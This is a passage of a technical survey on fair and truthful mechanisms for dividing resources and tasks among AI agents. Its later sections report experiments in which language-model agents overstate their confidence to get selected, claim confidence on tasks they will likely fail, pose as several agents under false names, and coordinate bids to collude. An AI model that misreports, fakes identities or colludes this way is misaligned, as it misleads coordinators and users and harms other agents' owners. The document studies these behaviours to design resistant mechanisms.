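Truthfulness also follows from the fixed proportions, as long as every task needs some of every resource. Suppose an agent lies and the common share changes from $s$ to $s'$. If $s'$ is no larger than $s$, the agent has no more of its true dominant resource than before, so it can't run more tasks. If $s'$ is larger, every other agent gets more of every resource, including the one that had run out. The liar then gets less of that resource, so it runs fewer tasks.

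The conflict over prices in the GPU pool example doesn't arise here, because agents don't report how much a task is worth. They report only what it uses, which the scheduler can often measure. The drawback is that an agent with urgent work gets no more than an agent with trivial work and the same needs.

A market could use the machines more fully, but agents could gain by lying. Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with one that gives each agent half of every resource and lets the agents trade at market prices. In the example, trading would let agent 1 run about 4.1 tasks and agent 2 about 1.6, with no resources left idle. But agent 2 could run 1.8 tasks by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

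*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) measures how much total utility is lost by requiring truthfulness, counting each agent's dominant share as its utility. The benchmark is the highest total utility of any envy-free allocation that leaves every agent at least as well off as an equal split of each resource. With two resources and $n$ agents, a truthful mechanism can meet the same fairness conditions and come within a factor of $1 + 1/n$ of the benchmark, or about 5% for 20 agents. With $m \geq 3$ resources, no truthful mechanism that always leaves every agent at least as well off as an equal split can guarantee more than $1/m$ of the benchmark. Adding bandwidth to CPUs and memory therefore lowers the best possible guarantee to a third, and using lotteries doesn't improve it.

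### Whole items without money

When items can't be divided and there is no money, envy is often unavoidable, so researchers use weaker standards of fairness. The most common is envy-freeness up to one item, which allows an agent to envy another's bundle only if the bundle contains an item whose removal would end the envy.

*Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) points out that with additive valuations and enough items, a truthful rule that makes no use of chance cannot guarantee that removing any fixed number of items would end the envy, even between two agents. If such a rule must also be Pareto-efficient, so that no other allocation helps one agent without hurting another, it must be serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns choosing what they want. *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (Barman and Verma, 2021)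 calls serial dictatorship notably unfair, since the first agent to choose can take everything.

Lotteries can remove the incentive to lie without using payments. Bu and Tao's mechanism for two agents gives each agent a one-half probability of receiving each item, whatever the agents report. An agent's expected value is therefore always half its value for all the items, so lying can't increase it. The reports affect only which items are grouped together, and the mechanism uses them to ensure that every possible outcome is envy-free up to one item.

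Suppose agent 1 values three tools at 5, 3 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 2, 3 and 4. The coordinator can put the second tool in one bundle and the other two in another, then toss a coin to decide which agent gets which bundle. The agent that gets the single tool values it at 3 and the other bundle at 6, but would prefer its own bundle if the other lacked its favourite tool. The total value is 9 either way, while an efficient allocation would reach 12.

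The guarantees weaken as the number of agents grows. For three agents, Bu and Tao's lottery ensures that envy would disappear if the envious agent gained one item and the other lost one. For $n$ agents, the envious agent may need to gain $(n-1)^2$ items and the other to lose $n-1$. With five agents, that means gaining 16 items and losing 4. The lottery's truthfulness also assumes that agents care only about their expected value. An agent that badly needs at least one tool might prefer to lie.

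The problem is again much easier with yes-or-no values. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) gives a mechanism for matroidal valuations that picks a clean Lorenz dominating allocation and breaks ties by a fixed priority order among agents. The mechanism is truthful and efficient without money, and any envy would disappear if the envied agent lost any one of its items. If the coordinator draws the order at random, no agent envies another's prospects before the draw. The subsidised egalitarian mechanism adds payments to remove any remaining envy. Barman and Verma prove that, in the version without money, no group of agents can all benefit by misreporting together.

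These results depend on an agent having no preference among the items it wants. Babaioff and colleagues let the values of wanted items vary between 1 and $1+\epsilon$, and show that no truthful mechanism without money can then always maximise total value, even if it uses lotteries. If each agent can use only one item, none can guarantee more than half of the maximum total value.

For additive valuations with a very small $\epsilon$, withholding one or two random items and allocating them separately, in the reverse of the main priority order, restores truthfulness. An agent that lies to get a slightly better item then risks losing a whole item. The proof requires $\epsilon$ to be less than $1/(nm^3)$ for $n$ agents and $m$ items. With five agents and 20 tools, an agent's values for the tools it wants must therefore differ by less than one part in 40,000.

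## Does the answer change when tasks are divided instead of resources?

Coordinators often divide tasks instead of resources, such as bugs to fix or documents to check. Each task takes an agent time or tokens, and every task has to be done. The conditions for truthfulness and envy-freeness stay the same. But an operator may care more about when the last task finishes than about the total time or tokens used, and an efficient rule, which minimizes that total, can make the last task finish late.

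### From values to costs

Let $c_i(S)$ be agent $i$'s cost of doing the tasks in bundle $S$, so that its valuation is $v_i(S) = -c_i(S)$. The coordinator now usually pays the agents, so write $r_i = -p_i$ for the amount that agent $i$ receives. Its utility is

$$u_i = r_i - c_i(a_i)$$

All three theorems still hold for tasks, because the proofs about cyclic monotonicity, local efficiency and the combined graph do not depend on whether valuations are positive or negative. With tasks, an allocation is efficient if it has the lowest total cost, and locally efficient if no reassignment of the existing bundles lowers total cost.

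Suppose a task would cost agent 1 one unit, agent 2 two units and agent 3 three units. The efficient rule gives the task to agent 1. With Clarke payments, each agent receives the amount its presence saves the others. Without agent 1, agent 2 would do the task at a cost of two units, so agent 1 receives two units and the others receive nothing.

This is truthful because no agent gains by misreporting its cost. Agent 1 receives 2 for any report below 2, and if it reported more than 2, it would lose the task and its profit of 1. Agent 2 could get the task only by reporting less than 1, and it would then receive 1 for work that costs it 2. It is also envy-free, because agent 2 would break even in agent 1's place and agent 3 would lose 1. Any payment to agent 1 between 1 and 2 would prevent envy, but truthfulness requires the top of that range.

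If each agent's costs add up across tasks, the coordinator can run a separate auction of this kind for every task. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2010), in *Envy-Free Makespan Approximation*, note that the result is envy-free. The earlier argument for superadditive valuations carries over, so Clarke payments also prevent envy when doing tasks together costs no more than doing them separately. For example, two tasks may need the same code repository, which an agent has to read only once. The argument does not cover agents that slow down as their workload grows.

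### Low total cost or an early finish

Suppose four agents divide four equal tasks. Each task takes agent 1 ten minutes and any other agent eleven. Total working time is lowest, at 40 minutes, if agent 1 does everything, but the batch then takes 40 minutes to finish. If each agent does one task, total working time rises to 43 minutes, but the batch finishes after 11.

The makespan is the time at which the last agent finishes, and a mechanism's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its makespan can exceed the shortest possible one. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, uses an example like the one above to show that the efficient rule's ratio approaches $n$ for $n$ agents. The ratio can't exceed $n$. If the shortest possible makespan is $T$, the agents in that schedule work for at most $nT$ in total. The efficient rule minimizes total working time,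 so its total is also at most $nT$, and no single agent can work longer than that.

### Envy-free schedules

Envy-freeness can also delay the finish. Suppose two agents need these times, in minutes:

| | Task a | Task b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 10 |

The fastest schedule gives task a to agent 1 and task b to agent 2, and takes 10 minutes. But no payments can make this schedule envy-free, because swapping the tasks would lower the total working time from 20 minutes to 19. Agent 2 would have to be paid at least 5 more than agent 1, or it would prefer task a. Agent 1 would then prefer task b, which takes it 4 minutes longer but pays at least 5 more. The fastest envy-free schedule swaps the tasks and takes 14 minutes.

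With many agents the delay can be longer, but it grows slowly. Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm whose makespan is at most of order $\log n$ times the shortest possible. It starts from the bundles of a fastest schedule, which takes time $T$, and works in phases:

1. It assigns the remaining bundles to agents, at most one each, at the lowest total cost.
2. If an agent would need more than $2T$ for its bundle, the algorithm sets that bundle aside and repeats the first step with the rest.
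3. When every assigned bundle takes at most $2T$, it fixes the assignment and starts a new phase with the bundles it set aside.

A phase that starts with $k$ bundles has a total cost of at most $kT$. Setting a bundle aside lowers the total by more than $2T$, so each phase sets aside at most half of its bundles. With 1,000 agents, there are therefore at most 10 phases. Each phase adds at most $2T$ to any agent's work, so the batch finishes within $20T$. Each phase is locally efficient, and so is their combination, because any reshuffle that lowered the combined cost would also lower the cost of at least one phase.

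This guarantee is weak for small groups. With eight agents it allows $8T$, which is no better than the efficient rule. An older algorithm by Hartline and colleagues has a ratio of $(n+1)/2$, which is lower when there are fewer than about 20 agents.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that for some batches, every envy-free schedule takes at least of order $\log n / \log\log n$ times as long as the fastest one. The full proof is in an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2009). It uses a long line of agents in which agent $i$ needs one unit of time for task $i$, and agents further down the line are slightly faster at that task, though never more than twice as fast. A few much slower agents are at the end. If every agent passes its bundle to the next in line, each task done before the end of the line takes slightly less time, and the time saved adds up to about half the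 natural logarithm of $n$. In a schedule that finishes early, the agents near the end have too little work for the extra time there to cancel this saving. The shift lowers the total time spent on tasks, so the schedule is not locally efficient.

In *Tight Lower Bounds on Envy-Free Makespan Approximation*, Fiat and Levavi (2012) announced a lower bound of order $\log n$, which would match the algorithm's guarantee. But in *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation*, Feldman, Garg and colleagues (2024) report that the proof has an error that, to their knowledge, nobody has fixed. The proof's last step does overstate the savings from shifting the bundles. In that step the savings grow roughly with the square of $\log n$, but with the times in Fiat and Levavi's paper they add up to only about one half. The proven bounds therefore still differ by a factor of order $\log\log n$.

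If agents can split tasks, the gap disappears. Cohen and colleagues prove that some fastest schedule is then always envy-free with suitable payments.

### Proportional schedules

Feldman and colleagues show that proportionality, a weaker standard of fairness, allows much faster schedules. An agent's burden is its cost minus its payment. A schedule is proportional if no agent's burden is greater than the average of the burdens it would have if it received each of the $n$ bundles with that bundle's payment. Under a proportional schedule, an agent may still envy another agent.

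They prove that a schedule has proportional payments exactly when its total cost is no higher than the expected cost of assigning every task at random. In the example with two agents, random assignment costs 7.5 for task a and 12 for task b on average, 19.5 in all. The fastest schedule, which costs 20, fails the test, and the swapped one, which costs 19, passes. (With only two agents, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent.)

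For any number of agents, some proportional schedule takes at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest schedule. To find it, the coordinator starts from the fastest schedule and considers $n$ ways of pairing up agents to exchange bundles. The average cost of the resulting schedules equals the cost of random assignment, so the lowest-cost schedule passes the test. The coordinator then goes through that schedule's pairs and makes one of two changes if it lowers total cost: undoing the exchange, or giving both bundles to one agent who can still finish within 1.5 times the original time.

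No smaller factor works in every case. In the example, as agent 1's time for task b rises from 14 towards 15, the time of the best proportional schedule also approaches 15. But if every agent would need the same total time to do the whole batch alone, at least one of the fastest schedules is proportional. The lower bound for envy-free schedules holds even in that case.

Feldman and colleagues leave open whether tolerating a small amount of envy would also reduce the ratio to a constant. They show only that the line of agents used in the older proof no longer rules this out when such envy is allowed.

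### Truthful schedules

The results on fair schedules assume that the coordinator knows how long each agent needs. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen asked how short a makespan a truthful mechanism can guarantee when this information is private. They conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below $n$, which the efficient rule achieves.

A ratio below 2 is impossible even for two agents. *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) gives a short version of Nisan and Ronen's argument. Two agents each need one hour for a shared task. Each also has a private task that only it can do, which at first takes no time. Suppose the mechanism gives the shared task to agent 1. Agent 1's times then change to slightly less than an hour for the shared task and a full hour for its private one.

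Under a truthful mechanism, the extra pay that agent 1 can get for the shared task depends only on agent 2's report. Agent 1 did the task when it required an hour, so it still does the task now that it requires less time. Agent 1 therefore works for almost two hours, although the batch would finish in one hour if agent 2 did the shared task.

Over the next two decades, researchers raised this lower bound only from 2 to almost 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) then proved a bound of $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$, the first that grows with the number of agents. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács settled the question in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023; *Journal of the ACM*, 2026) by proving the full bound of $n$. This bound holds even with unlimited computing time, so faster algorithms can't overcome it.

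In their proof, one agent, the root, shares a different task with each of the other $n-1$ agents. They show that for every truthful mechanism with a ratio of at most $n$, there are processing times for which the root gets all the shared tasks, even though it needs about $n-1$ times as long to do them as the others would need working in parallel. Adding a private task for the root then raises the ratio to $n$, as in the argument with two agents.

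Randomness can roughly halve this ratio. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if lying cannot raise any agent's utility, averaged over the mechanism's random choices. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, November 2026) proved that every such mechanism has a ratio of at least $(n+1)/2$. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proved the same bound in a different way. Li gave another proof and constructed a mechanism that reaches the bound exactly for seven or more agents.

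The number again comes from the root. Suppose every task takes one hour. If the mechanism treats agents symmetrically and decides each shared task on its own, the root gets its private task plus, on average, half of the $n-1$ shared tasks, for a total of $(n+1)/2$ hours. The best schedule takes one hour. The hard part of the proofs is showing that linking the decisions about different tasks doesn't help.

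When costs are additive and the coordinator does not use lotteries, requiring envy-freeness as well as truthfulness does not worsen the best possible worst-case ratio. The efficient rule with Clarke payments has both properties, and the proof of the conjecture shows that no truthful mechanism without lotteries has a better ratio. Relaxing envy-freeness to proportionality would therefore not improve the ratio.

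### Agents that differ only in speed

In Nisan and Ronen's problem, each agent can take a different amount of time on each task. In a simpler model, each task has a known length and each agent has one private number, the time $t_i$ it needs per unit of length. Agent $i$'s cost is $t_i$ times its workload, the total length of its tasks.

When tasks are divided, truthfulness and envy-freeness are each compatible with the fastest schedule on their own. Payments can make a rule truthful exactly when an agent never gets more work by reporting that it is slower, and some rule that always picks a fastest schedule meets this condition. Payments can make a schedule envy-free exactly when no agent has more work than a faster agent. If a slower agent had more work in a fastest schedule, the two agents could swap workloads without delaying the finish.

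The two properties together do cause a delay. In *Lower Bound for Envy-Free and Truthful Makespan Approximation on Related Machines*, Lisa Fleischer and Zhenghui Wang prove that a mechanism without randomness cannot have a ratio below $2 - 1/n$ if it is truthful, envy-free, individually rational and anonymous. Anonymous means that the outcome depends on agents' reports and not on their names.

The case of two agents and two tasks, with lengths 1 and 2, shows the idea. Let $w(x, y)$ be the workload of an agent that needs time $x$ per unit when its rival needs $y$. Let $h(y)$ be the utility of an agent that needs no time at all when its rival needs $y$. Under truthful payments, an agent's utility falls with its time per unit at a rate equal to its workload:

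$$u(x, y) = h(y) - \int_0^x w(s, y)\, ds$$

Anonymity means that $h$ is the same function for both agents.

Envy-freeness limits how large $h$ can be. Suppose one agent needs 1 per unit and the other needs a much longer time $\alpha$. The workload is never more than 3, so the fast agent's utility is at least $h(\alpha) - 3$. If the slow agent had the fast agent's work and pay, its utility would be at most $3(\alpha - 1)$ lower than the fast agent's. Its actual utility is at most $h(1)$, so it envies the fast agent unless

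$$h(\alpha) \;\leq\; 3\alpha + h(1)$$

Individual rationality pushes $h$ up. An agent's utility must not become negative however slow the agent is, so $h(\alpha)$ must be at least the whole area under the workload curve $w(s, \alpha)$. Suppose the mechanism has a finite ratio $c$ and gives some work to an agent that needs $2\alpha$ when its rival needs $\alpha$. The area then has three parts:

- For $s$ below $\alpha/(3c)$, the agent must get all 3 units of work, because otherwise the makespan would be more than $c$ times the shortest possible.
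- For $s$ from there up to $\alpha$, it is the faster agent, so envy-freeness gives it at least the task of length 2.
- For $s$ between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, truthfulness gives it at least 1 unit, since it would get that much even at $2\alpha$.

The area is therefore at least $3\alpha + \alpha/(3c)$. Because $h(1)$ is fixed, this exceeds $3\alpha + h(1)$ when $\alpha$ is large enough. The mechanism must then give all the work to the faster agent, which takes $3\alpha$. Giving the short task to the slower agent would have taken only $2\alpha$, so the ratio is at least 3/2.

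The general proof uses one task of length $n$ and $n-1$ tasks of length 1, with one agent that is $n$ times as fast as the others. If the fast agent does everything, the batch takes $2n-1$ units of its time instead of $n$. With ten agents, that is 1.9 times as long.

Fleischer and Wang also show that a natural rule can pass both separate tests and still lack payments that satisfy all their conditions. Their example is the rule for two agents that minimises the makespan and breaks ties in favour of lower total time. More generally, if measuring speed in different units never changes the allocation, the only rule that works for two agents of different speeds gives everything to the faster one, and this rule has a ratio of 2. They also checked the published rules with ratios below $n$ that pass both tests, and found that none has suitable payments. They leave open whether any mechanism with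 all the properties has a better ratio than the efficient rule's $n$.

### Which model fits AI agents?

Copies of one language model running on different hardware differ almost only in speed, if the coordinator can estimate in advance how many tokens each task needs. This no longer holds if some tasks are too large for one machine's memory, because the slowdown then depends on the task. If the operator can measure the hardware's speed itself, the agents have nothing to misreport, and the operator can use a fastest schedule with envy-free payments.

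A team with a coding agent, a vision agent and a search agent fits the model in which each agent can take a different amount of time on each task. Computer scientists call this scheduling on unrelated machines. Fiat and Levavi introduce it using the example of workers who each have their own specialisation.

The table gives the best ratios that deterministic mechanisms can guarantee for $n$ agents. In the last row, the mechanisms must also be individually rational and, for agents that differ only in speed, anonymous.

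| Requirement | Agents that differ only in speed | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 3/2 |
| Envy-free | 1 | Between order $\log n/\log\log n$ and order $\log n$ |
| Truthful | 1 | $n$ |
| Truthful and envy-free | Between $2 - 1/n$ and $n$ | $n$ |

Some groups of specialists are easier to schedule. Christodoulou and colleagues describe a truthful mechanism by Lavi and Swamy that has a ratio of 2 when every task takes an agent one of two known times. It could suit agents that are fast when they already have a task's files loaded and slow when they don't. Christodoulou and colleagues also cite a result that the efficient rule's ratio is only of order $\log n/\log\log n$ when times are drawn randomly under certain assumptions.

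The efficient rule does worst when one agent is slightly better than the others at everything, as in the example with four equal tasks. If each agent is clearly best at its own kind of task and the batch contains similar amounts of each kind, the efficient rule spreads the work out. An operator can check how well the rule does this by comparing its finishing times on past batches with those of the fastest schedules the operator can find.

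## Do AI agents behave as the theorems assume?

The theorems about truthfulness assume that each agent has a valuation, tries to maximise its value minus its payment, and acts alone. Under these assumptions, an agent in a truthful mechanism does best by reporting its valuation honestly. Experiments have found AI agents that report falsely even though the truth would serve them best, and also cases where the assumptions fail and a false report benefits the agent. Clearer rules or a better model can correct the first problem, but the second requires a different mechanism.

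### Mistakes in truthful auctions

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the three-bidder auction from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* 30 times with each of two small, old language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and at most 65 to the others, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The bidder who valued the item at 90 won every time. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

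This is a mild failure, because any bid in that range beats 65 and leaves the price unchanged. The test shows that one model bid inexactly when doing so cost it nothing, but not how it would bid in a close auction. It also shows that an operator can't infer honest bidding from efficient outcomes.

The two researchers also asked three agents to divide five tasks among themselves, without a coordinator or payments. The agents had six rounds to settle on an identical assignment. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials, and that assignment was only 52% efficient. With this setup, the trials did not test whether the agents were truthful.

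*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports a larger test with four older models. Three bidders had private values drawn at random from $0 to $49. In one version, they submitted sealed bids under the second-price rule. In the other, the price rose in small steps and each bidder chose whether to stay or leave, until only one was left. The two versions have the same best strategy and the same outcome if everybody follows it. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

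| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average in sealed-bid auctions. The most common written plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o hardly adjusted to the payment rule, bidding on average 82% of its value when winners paid their own bid and 88% when they paid the second-highest bid.

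The rising price makes the right choice easier to see. While the price is below an agent's value, leaving means it gets nothing, and staying until the price reaches its value can't make it worse off. The agent can see this without predicting what its rivals will do. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof.

Underbidding can cause envy even when it doesn't change the winner. Suppose the three agents with values of 10, 7 and 4 for a GPU slot all bid 88% of their values. Agent 1 still wins but pays 6.16 instead of 7, so agent 2 would gain 0.84 from getting the slot at that price. This envy isn't visible in the reported values, because agent 2 reported a value of 6.16. If only agent 1 underbids, and by more than 30%, agent 2 wins and total value also drops.

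Better instructions reduced the errors. Zhu and colleagues measured an average error of 3.20 dollars in either direction with sealed bids. The error fell to 1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether an agent wins but not what it pays, and to 1.29 when the prompt also described what happens after winning and after losing. Prompts that asked agents to predict their rivals' bids raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93. Agents don't need such predictions under a truthful mechanism, so a coordinator shouldn't ask for them.

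Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also tested a group that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and they describe more capable models as already close to truthful bidding. Another language model, used as a judge, found that 45% of the newer models' plans explained why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans. Even these newer models are no longer the latest, and an auction for one item is the easiest case. None of these experiments required agents to value many different bundles, as they would have to if a coordinator were dividing several tools among them.

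Results are similar for rules without payments. In deferred acceptance, applicants rank schools, each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, and rejected applicants move on to their next choice. Applicants can't gain by misreporting their rankings. Zhu and colleagues found that the four older models nevertheless put 1% to 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Adding a sentence explaining that a rejection only sends an applicant to their next choice cut the average from 4.2% to 0.2%.

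Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language-model agents ranked their options honestly much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But the agents were not always more honest under top trading cycles, a truthful rule in which participants exchange priorities, than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not truthful.

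### When a false report pays

In many agent systems, the coordinator asks each agent how confident it is in its answer and passes on only the answers with the highest reported confidence. If an agent benefits from being selected, reporting its confidence honestly is no longer its best strategy. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents on 200 web-search queries. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the coordinator selected two of the six.

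Each agent reported its confidence again under different payoffs, with its answer, evidence and initial confidence held fixed. Reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when selection brought a benefit than when the request was neutral. Of the agents that could gain selection by exaggerating, 95.8% reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff.

A common remedy is to score each report against the outcome with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. This reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Under the rule in the experiment, overstating a probability by $d$ costs an agent $\eta d^2$ on average, where $\eta$ is the weight of the score. Crossing the cutoff brings a fixed benefit $b$, so exaggeration pays whenever

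$$b > \eta d^2$$

If an agent gets a benefit of 0.1 from being selected and the score has a weight of 1, the agent gains by overstating its confidence by up to about 0.3, provided that gets it selected. An agent close enough to the cutoff can gain by exaggerating no matter how heavily the coordinator weights the score.

Zhou and colleagues therefore change the payments. Their mechanism subtracts the benefit of selection, adds a Clarke payment, and rewards agents for accurate probabilities and for verified results in random audits. The agents also had a tool that calculated their expected payoff from each possible report. With the tool, reports differed from the agents' initial beliefs by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.325 under scoring alone. A simpler mechanism that only subtracts the benefit and scores the reports had a slightly smaller average difference, 0.007.

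Both mechanisms require the coordinator to know how much an agent values being selected. An agent with a hidden reason to want selection therefore still has an incentive to exaggerate. In simulations where the coordinator's estimate of this value was off by 5%, the mechanism with the Clarke payment selected the right agents in the right order only 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler mechanism.

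In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not the agent succeeds. They prove that in their two-round model, always reporting honestly is never an equilibrium. If the user believed the agent was honest, the agent could claim high confidence in a hard task, and the user would attribute a failure to bad luck.

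A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success, to separate dishonesty from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and 0.192 within it.

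The model mostly acted on its own payoff estimates, choosing the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time when the two differed. But it misjudged the user, estimating a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report when the user was certain to do so. Such a misjudgment would do no harm under a truthful mechanism.

These two experiments are not counterexamples to the theorems, because the original payoffs rewarded exaggeration and the agents mostly responded to them.

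### Valuations that depend on the prompt

A language model may value the same outcomes differently under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem that VCG mechanisms fail for such agents because some set of prompts always gives an agent a profitable lie. But the lie in the proof is an ordinary misreport, which VCG mechanisms already make unprofitable. The proof gives agent 1 one prompt and has it lie by reporting the valuation that another prompt would have produced. It then calculates the utility of both the truthful report and the lie with the valuation from the actual prompt, so the agent's valuation never changes between report and outcome.

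The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it uses the Clarke payment with its sign reversed. Let $a$ be the allocation if agent 1 reports honestly and $a'$ the allocation if it lies. Let $D$ be how much more agent 1 values $a$ than $a'$, and $\alpha$ how much more the other agents do. The correct Clarke payment is higher by $\alpha$ after the lie, so lying changes agent 1's utility by

$$-D - \alpha$$

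The coordinator chose $a$ because $a$ has the highest total value when agent 1 is honest, so $D + \alpha$ cannot be negative and agent 1 cannot gain by lying. With the sign reversed, the change is $\alpha - D$, which can be positive.

Such a payment rule would fail even for agents with only one prompt. In the auction for a GPU slot, the winner would receive a payment equal to the second-highest bid. Agent 3, which values the slot at 4, could report 11, win the slot and also receive 10.

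Under VCG, an agent does best by truthfully reporting the fixed valuation that determines its utility, whatever that valuation is. But envy can arise if a new instruction changes the valuation after the agent has reported it. Suppose that by the time the slot becomes available, it will be worth either 10 or 2 to agent 1, with equal probability. If agent 1 cares about its average utility, its best report is 6, the average value. Agent 2, with a value of 7, then wins and pays 6. If the slot turns out to be worth 10 to agent 1, agent 1 envies agent 2 by 4 (10 − 6), even though both agents made their best possible reports. Collecting reports later, or again after instructions change, would reduce this problem.

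The valuation in the prompt may also differ from what the agent's owner wants. A truthful mechanism gives the agent a reason to report the valuation it acts on, but it can't correct a prompt that misstates the owner's needs.

Prompts can also change an agent's bids without changing its valuation. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models in their study to be risk-averse, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, although each agent's value for the item was the same and honest bidding was still best. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for agents with limited foresight. The models' failure to find the best report supports that recommendation, which doesn't depend on the theorem about VCG.

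### One agent under several names

The theorems assume that the coordinator knows which reports come from which agent. An AI agent can often easily create copies of itself or new accounts, and VCG mechanisms may then reward it for posing as several agents.

Suppose agent 1 values a GPU and a software licence together at 10, agent 2 values the pair at 9, and neither has any use for one item without the other. These valuations are superadditive, so Clarke payments are truthful and envy-free. If both agents are honest, agent 1 gets the pair and pays 9.

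Now suppose agent 2 registers under two names, one bidding 9 for the GPU and the other bidding 9 for the licence. These bids total 18, compared with 10 from agent 1, so the coordinator gives one item to each name. If either name were absent, the remaining bidders could reach a value of 10, with the pair going to agent 1. With both names present, the bidders other than that name get 9, so each name pays 1. Agent 2 gets the pair for 2 and gains 7, while the true total value drops from 10 to 9.

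The coordinator's envy check doesn't detect the problem because each name has only one item, and agent 1 has no use for a single item. But agent 2 holds both items under two names and pays a total of 2. Agent 1 would have gained 8 by getting both at that price.

Selling the GPU and the licence as one bundle removes the incentive to bid under false names. In a second-price auction for a single item or bundle, an extra bid under a false name may raise the price but can't lower it. So although this simple auction sacrifices efficiency, as described earlier, it has an advantage when the coordinator can't verify identities.

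An owner gains even more from false names when the coordinator pays subsidies. Under the subsidised egalitarian mechanism of Goko and colleagues, when agents all want the same single item, each one that doesn't get it receives a subsidy of 1. An owner who registers ten copies that want the item therefore collects at least 9. Mechanisms that rely on subsidies to prevent envy need reliable identity checks.

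Rules without payments have the same weakness. If two agents want only GPU time, Dominant Resource Fairness gives each agent half of the pool. If one of them registers under three names, it gets three-quarters.

### Copies that share an owner

Even genuine copies with their own tasks may serve one owner. The coordinator then has to decide whether to treat them as several agents or one. In the earlier example with two tools, agent 1 could use one tool and valued each at 2. Agent 2 could use both and valued them at 1 and 2. Suppose agent 2 is an owner with two copies, each of which can use one tool and values the tools at 1 and 2.

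| How the owner takes part | Agent 1 pays | The owner pays | The owner's utility | Does agent 1 envy anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one agent with a capacity of 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| As two copies that both report honestly | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| As two copies, one of which reports no interest | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

Agent 1 gets tool a in every row, and the owner gets tool b. When both copies report honestly, they compete for tool b and drive its price up to 2. The outcome is envy-free, as the theorem about equal capacities guarantees, and neither copy could gain by lying if it cared only about its own utility. But the owner saves 2 by telling one copy to report no interest.

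Treating the owner as one agent removes this incentive but brings back the unequal capacities that cause envy. An operator that runs many copies of one agent can therefore rely on the theorem about equal capacities only if each copy pursues its own utility. If the copies act for a few owners of different sizes, the theorem still applies to the copies but not to their owners.

### Collusion between owners

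Agents with different owners can also coordinate their reports. A truthful mechanism prevents an agent from gaining by misreporting alone, but a group may still gain by misreporting together.

Suppose there are two identical GPUs. Agents 1 and 2 can each use one and value it at 4, and agent 3 needs both and values the pair at 10. If all three report honestly, agent 3 gets both. If agents 1 and 2 both report 10, each gets a GPU and pays nothing, because either one's report alone is as high as agent 3's. Total value drops from 10 to 8. Neither could have gained by lying alone, since it would have had to pay 6 for a GPU it values at 4.

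The outcome is envy-free even on the true valuations, because agent 3 has no use for a single GPU. The colluding agents don't have to pay each other, because both gain directly. A coordinator would have to look for this kind of collusion in messages or bidding patterns.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents running on Gemini Pro coordinated their bids in an auction that divides one resource in proportion to the bids and charges each agent its own bid. In one case, the whole resource was worth 2 to each of two agents. If each agent maximises its immediate utility, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource, and has a utility of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has a utility of 0.9.

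Agents told to consider only the current round converged on the selfish bids. Other agents played ten rounds with an explanation of the benefit of lower bids and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. These agents lowered their bids together until they came close to the best joint outcome. Their prompt almost fully described the collusive strategy, so the experiment shows that the agents could carry it out but doesn't show whether they would have come up with it on their own.

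Yao and colleagues report that collusion among more than two agents came close to the best joint outcome when the agents could see each other's bids, but not when they saw only the total. A coordinator can make collusion harder by publishing less about individual bids, but this also makes its work harder for others to check.

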